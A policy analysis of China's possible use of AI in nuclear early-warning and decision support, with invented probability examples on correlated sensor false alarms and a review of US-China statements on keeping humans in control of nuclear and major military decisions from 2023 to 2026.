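China has both kinds of sensor, but Richter and Tom (2026) judge in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Jamestown Foundation) that it probably has no such rule. They base this on the work of Chinese researchers, who propose many technical fixes for false alarms, such as comparing several radar scans before reporting a target, but few political rules that might slow a response. Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The Chinese writers worried mainly about missing a real attack, while American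 military analysts worried more about false alarms. The Chinese concern fits a country with a small arsenal, which could lose most of its weapons to one missed attack.

An example with invented numbers shows why a second sensor would help. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in a million, and a sensor catches 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. Over 100 million days, the sensor would catch 99 of the 100 expected attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms. When it goes off, the chance that an attack is under way is therefore only about 1 per cent.

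If a second sensor were just as good and made its mistakes independently, both would go off in about 98 of the 100 attacks, but on only about 1 day without an attack. When both went off, the chance of a real attack would be about 99 per cent.

| Source of the alarm | Real attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| One sensor, with AI removing 99 of every 100 false alarms | 99 | 100 | 50% |
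| Two independent sensors | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two sensors that share 1 in 100 of their false alarms | 98 | about 100 | 49% |
| Two sensors that share all their false alarms | 98 | 10,000 | 1% |

The last two rows show how AI could do harm. Chinese researchers, some of them at a missile test complex in Xinjiang, are working on systems that combine data from several sensors into a single assessment. If one AI system processes the feeds from two sensors, a flaw in its training could cause it to detect a missile wrongly in both. The screen would then show two sensors agreeing when one program had made a single mistake. Even if the sensors share only 1 false alarm in 100, the chance that an attack reported by both is real falls from 99 to 49 per cent.

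Merging data can smooth out noise, keep the system working when one sensor fails and save time. Richter and Tom accept these advantages and do not claim that merging rules out a second check. But they worry that officers with a few minutes left may rely on a high-confidence combined answer instead of asking what each sensor detected.

Better analysis could also expose false alarms, as the Chinese optimists hope. The second row of the table partly supports them. If AI removed 99 of every 100 false alarms without missing more attacks, an alarm from one sensor would mean a 50 per cent chance of attack instead of 1 per cent. That is a big improvement, but a second independent sensor provides a far larger one. China could get both benefits by running a separate program on each feed and showing officers the two results side by side. The programs would also need different training data, or they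 could still make the same mistakes.

How likely an alarm is to be real depends as much on the daily chance of attack as on the equipment. If leaders in a crisis believe that chance has risen to 1 in 1,000, a single alarm from the original sensor implies a 91 per cent chance of attack. They may be right, but if they have misjudged the other side's intentions, they will find a false alarm convincing too, and a better sensor will not correct their misjudgment.

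Richter and Tom say they cannot judge China's rules with high confidence because the system is secret. They would change their minds if they saw separate AI assessments for each kind of sensor, merged results that only support a decision, or more discussion by Chinese leaders of false alarms, but they find few such signs at present. Published research is only indirect evidence, though, because a rule for authorising nuclear launches is unlikely to appear in a technical journal.

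Governments could learn more by telling each other how they check warnings. Hayes (2026), in *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*, summarises the American military's procedures for avoiding and managing errors and suggests that nuclear states share such procedures as a minimum first step.

### Would China let a machine retaliate?

Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to automate retaliation. They cite a 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper that used false alarms from 1980 and 1983 to argue against it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that authoritarian leaders are especially reluctant to hand consequential decisions to anyone or anything else. It says that only Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order a nuclear launch in China.

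That arrangement is hard to combine with launch under attack, because officers would have to reach Xi, explain the warning and get an answer within minutes, at any hour. According to Asia Times, Logan and Saunders think launching under attack could require leaders to authorize others in advance to launch. More people could then start a nuclear war by mistake. If AI saved a few minutes of analysis, it could reduce the pressure to delegate, provided officers used the time to check the alarm and Xi used it to consider his decision.

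## Why has China been wary of promising human control, and what would make a promise credible?

In September 2024, China declined to sign a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but two months later it made a similar promise with the United States. If Chinese leaders don't want to let a machine retaliate, such a promise should require them to give up little. Zhao offered explanations for the refusal at the time, and later events support some of them better than others.

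### Zhao's comments in 2023 and 2024

Before Biden met Xi in California in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that they were about to pledge not to use AI in controlling nuclear warheads. But Zhao told Breaking Defense that the two sides "may not be there yet" on a formal agreement about AI. The meeting produced only a plan for experts to discuss AI's risks.

At that stage, Zhao explained China's wariness mostly as a dispute over who writes the rules. In February 2023 the United States had launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 45 other countries had since joined, but China had not. Zhao said Beijing was still trying to counter American efforts to set standards for military AI, and that it often objects to the word "responsible" as political and lacking a clear meaning. He also thought China was reluctant to give the UN General Assembly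 a larger role. China had just abstained on a resolution about autonomous weapons, which passed by 164 votes to 5. China prefers talks in Geneva, where any country can block a decision.

Other countries had doubts about a nuclear promise too. The first version of the American declaration called for human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States removed this language because, according to the State Department's Bonnie Jenkins, it might have kept some countries from joining. In May 2024 another American official said the United States would welcome a pledge of human control from China and Russia, as GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reports.

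A similar commitment appeared that September in the "Blueprint for Action", the final document of a summit on military AI in Seoul. It called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). China attended the summit but did not sign the blueprint, which was not legally binding and set no penalties.

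Zhao offered four possible reasons, which APLN reproduces:

- Beijing wanted to join the discussions without making specific commitments that might tie its hands later.
- It wanted to delay joining international rules as a protest against American controls on advanced chips.
- It may have worried that accepting the principle would bring more pressure to be open about its nuclear weapons and NC3.
- It may not have wanted to support a mostly Western-led event, organised by an American ally, or a proposal that it knew Russia opposed.

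Zhao stated the first two as facts about China's approach and was more tentative about the others. He also said it was hard to tell whether the nuclear clause was the main obstacle. The blueprint contained many general commitments on military AI, any of which China might have feared would limit its options. According to Zhao, Chinese nuclear policy experts had largely supported the principle that AI should not authorise a nuclear launch. Their support doesn't show what the military wants, but it suggests that the idea was not especially controversial in China.

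### What the Lima statement showed

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and endorsed keeping "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China had never said this before. Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* reports that an official Chinese summary made the same point.

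The Lima statement fits the chip explanation worst. American chip controls were still in force, and Biden's team was urging the incoming Trump administration to keep them. Xi criticised the controls at the same meeting, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), but still endorsed human control. The chip dispute did not prevent a short statement between two presidents, though China may still have used it as a reason to stay out of broader international rules, which is what Zhao suggested.

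Zhao's point about Western-led events holds up better. In Lima, China and the United States met as equals, no American ally was the host, and China was not asked to sign a document that others had drafted. This also fits the wish for equal standing that Zhao sees behind much of China's nuclear policy. Russia's opposition evidently did not stop Xi from agreeing.

The Lima statement also required much less of China than the Seoul blueprint did. Seoul's "all actions" could include analysing a radar signal or preparing a list of targets, while Lima's "the decision" might cover only the final order. Under the Lima statement, China did not have to reveal anything about its command system or accept limits on other uses of AI. This is consistent with Zhao's view that Beijing wanted to keep its options open and avoid pressure for transparency, though it does not prove either motive.

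The Lima meeting is the strongest evidence for Zhao's caveat. China accepted the nuclear principle there once it was separate from most of the blueprint's other commitments. According to the American account, both leaders also agreed to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", so Beijing's objection to the word "responsible" was apparently not absolute.

There are simpler explanations for the timing. Biden was about to leave office, and Xi said at the meeting that China was ready to work with the next administration. A promise that required little of China may have been a convenient way to show goodwill.

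### From Lima to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026 and met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the September meeting. In its account, China said that "AI must be kept under human control". The United States, in its own, announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents.

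The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader understanding on CNBC. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview, he said neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

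This goes further than Lima because it includes conventional war, so it also bears on the danger of entanglement. But "involved" is weaker than "control", since an officer who approves a hundred targets in ten minutes is involved yet may have no time to question any of them. Nobody has defined "major" either. Bessent was answering questions on television, so his exact words may not match anything the two presidents agreed.

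China's official account is less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's own call and does not mention military action or nuclear weapons in connection with AI. The presidents may have agreed on more in private, or Bessent may have presented a general remark as a specific commitment. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

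| Statement | What humans should control | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| First version of the American declaration, February 2023 | All actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Did not join the declaration |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | All actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons | Did not sign |
| Lima, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed |
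| Washington, September 2026 | AI in general | Included this in its own account |
| Shenzhen, November 2026, according to Bessent | Major military actions, with a human "involved" | Xinhua does not mention this |
| Shenzhen, November 2026, according to Xinhua | AI in general | Xi called for this |

China has accepted a narrow promise about the final nuclear decision and has made very general statements about AI. It has not joined the two documents that covered more of how a nuclear decision is made. This fits Zhao's view that the government avoids specific commitments. But both documents came from the United States or its allies, so it is unclear whether China objected more to their content or to their sponsors.

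The Shenzhen meeting is also a second test of the chip explanation. Xi called for human control even though the US Commerce Department had, three days earlier, further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China is also no longer alone in resisting international rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump opposed them on the day of the meeting.

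### What the promises leave open

The largest gap is the use of AI in warning and decision support. Suppose China's sensors report incoming missiles. Each of these arrangements might satisfy the Lima statement:

- Officers examine the data from each sensor and brief the leader, who orders retaliation.
- Software combines the data, reports a 97 per cent chance of attack and recommends a response. The leader approves it within a minute.
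- During a crisis, the leader authorises software to launch if it detects nuclear explosions in China and Beijing stops answering.

In the last case, a human has made a decision, but before the attack and without knowing what would trigger the launch. The Lima wording does not specify whether that counts as human control over "the decision".

Neither government seems eager to close this gap. RSIS found that recent American and Chinese AI policies do not mention the use of AI in NC3, and considered it unrealistic to expect the two countries to limit such use. Yuan's (2026) review of Chinese debates on the subject includes the view that generative AI can be a core tool for producing decision-support information on a changing battlefield. In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) suggest that governments work out exactly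 how much human control they need and set clear limits on the amount and kinds of AI they put into nuclear and related systems.

The two countries would also need to use terms in the same way. American and Chinese experts have met since 2019 in an unofficial dialogue run by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that they decided to write parallel lists of definitions so that each side could see what the other meant. By October 2025 they had not agreed on a common list, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025). The Chinese experts had begun to define "meaningful human control", a term the American list did not include.

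A promise can have no effect if its terms are defined too narrowly. According to Breaking Defense, China tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can switch it off once it is running. Hardly any weapon fits that description, so China can support a ban on autonomous weapons and still build nearly all the systems other countries would want to ban. A promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control would be just as easy to keep if it defined AI control that narrowly.

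Verification is harder still, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot show how a command centre uses a computer's advice. Inspectors would need to see inside NC3, where they might learn how to disable it, and engineers could change the software after the inspectors left. Zhao's point about transparency matters most here, because the more evidence China gave that it was keeping its promise, the more it would have to reveal about the system it most wants to hide. The United States would have the same problem.

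Domestic law can make a promise a little more credible. According to AI Frontiers, an American defence law for the 2025 fiscal year calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Beijing can read that law and would probably notice if Congress repealed it, but it cannot check what happens inside an American command centre.

### Proposals for firmer limits

*Advancing human control of military AI*, published by Brookings in September 2026, contains more specific proposals from an American and a Chinese participant in the Brookings dialogue. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems or its strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wanted the two governments to rule out AI independently deciding to use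 nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems. He also called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems, and a military hotline for AI incidents.

The proposed limits on cyberattacks avoid part of the transparency problem because they cover what each country does to the other, so neither has to open its own command system. They would still be difficult to enforce, since a country under attack might not know who was responsible, let alone whether a person had approved the attack. The limits might do more good before a crisis, by giving each military a reason to stop its own AI from attacking the wrong network.

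A hotline could let one government explain that its AI had malfunctioned before the other retaliated. But Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that the existing military hotline is much use. According to AsiaOne, she points out that Chinese officials refused American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. Chinese officers generally wait for the top leadership to agree on a response, which can take days. Even a slow hotline might help if China kept to delayed retaliation, but it would almost certainly be too late under a policy of launch under attack.

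Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by mid-September. The incident channel that Washington announced later that month resembles Jiang's hotline, although American officials had already approached Beijing with a similar proposal. Lonergan notes that the dialogue and the channel have no means of verification or enforcement. She compares them to the voluntary measures the United States and the Soviet Union used to reduce misunderstandings during the Cold War.

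A June 2026 article in AI Frontiers raises a more basic objection to the whole effort, arguing that no leader would hand a machine the most important decision of their life. In its view, Biden and Xi could easily agree to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons because neither would have considered allowing it. The article also cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions. It argues that AI is more likely to contribute to nuclear war by fuelling an arms race, misleading people or enabling weapons that leave leaders less time to think.

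The argument about leaders' motives is persuasive, and it helps explain why the Lima statement was possible. The procurement evidence is weaker because a military would be unlikely to advertise its most secret nuclear projects. The author also thinks leaders would not follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. That is probably true, but a leader with ten minutes to decide may have little to judge by except the machine's report. The objection is therefore strongest against treating launch authority as the main problem, and it gives governments more reason to discuss warning and decision support.

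### Zhao's wider remedy

Zhao's proposals start from the distrust between the two governments, each of which believes it is only responding to the other. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao sees little prospect of an arms control agreement soon and asks each government to look harder at how its policies appear to the other. Chinese analysts, for example, judge whether a country's nuclear strategy is aggressive by asking whether it uses nuclear weapons to deal with non-nuclear threats and whether it aims to win a nuclear war. They think the United States does both, though Washington denies that it plans to fight a nuclear war.

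In his Foreign Affairs essay, Zhao applies this to the fear that the other side will use nuclear weapons first. China has suggested that the United States adopt or negotiate a no-first-use policy like its own. Zhao thinks that would not be credible enough, because even a sincere pledge might not survive a major crisis. American officials also worry that China could, for example, explode a weapon over the ocean as a warning, or high in the atmosphere to disable electronics, and say that this was not first use.

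Zhao would begin with talks about what each side would need to see in the other's forces and deployments to believe such a promise. China could then be more open about its shorter-range nuclear forces, which matter most in a regional war. After that, the United States could limit its deployment of tactical nuclear weapons in Asia in return for similar limits on China's short-range systems.

There are good reasons to doubt that Beijing would accept the bargain. Zhao himself writes that China's leaders think the build-up is working, because Washington has become more careful about Taiwan and more interested in a stable relationship. Xi's purges have also made generals afraid to support anything politically risky, including arms control. The American side of the bargain mainly concerns future deployments, while China already has a large force of DF-26 missiles. Beijing may also see an advantage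 in keeping Washington unsure which of those missiles are nuclear.

Zhao wrote this about first use, but the reasoning also applies to human control. Both promises depend on what leaders would do under pressure, and neither is easy to check. By the same logic, what China does with its weapons would be more convincing than another statement about AI. If it kept most warheads in storage, its leaders would have less need for software that could produce an answer within minutes. If China began fitting warheads to missiles, the United States might also be able to detect some of the preparations. China could offer this reassurance without revealing any software, but it would lose the ability to launch most of its force quickly.

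Zhao also thinks Beijing responds better to collective international pressure than to American demands, and has been more open to proposals involving all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A joint promise by those five countries would not look like a Western-led initiative. The United States, Britain and France had already committed to human control before the Seoul summit, and China has accepted a narrower commitment. Russia would be the main obstacle if it still opposes the idea.

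In May 2026 Zhao saw the coming meetings between Trump and Xi as an opportunity to begin talks on preventing first use. The two presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", a phrase nuclear experts often use to mean much the same as crisis stability. Xinhua applies it to the whole relationship, alongside trade, drugs and Taiwan, and does not mention nuclear weapons.
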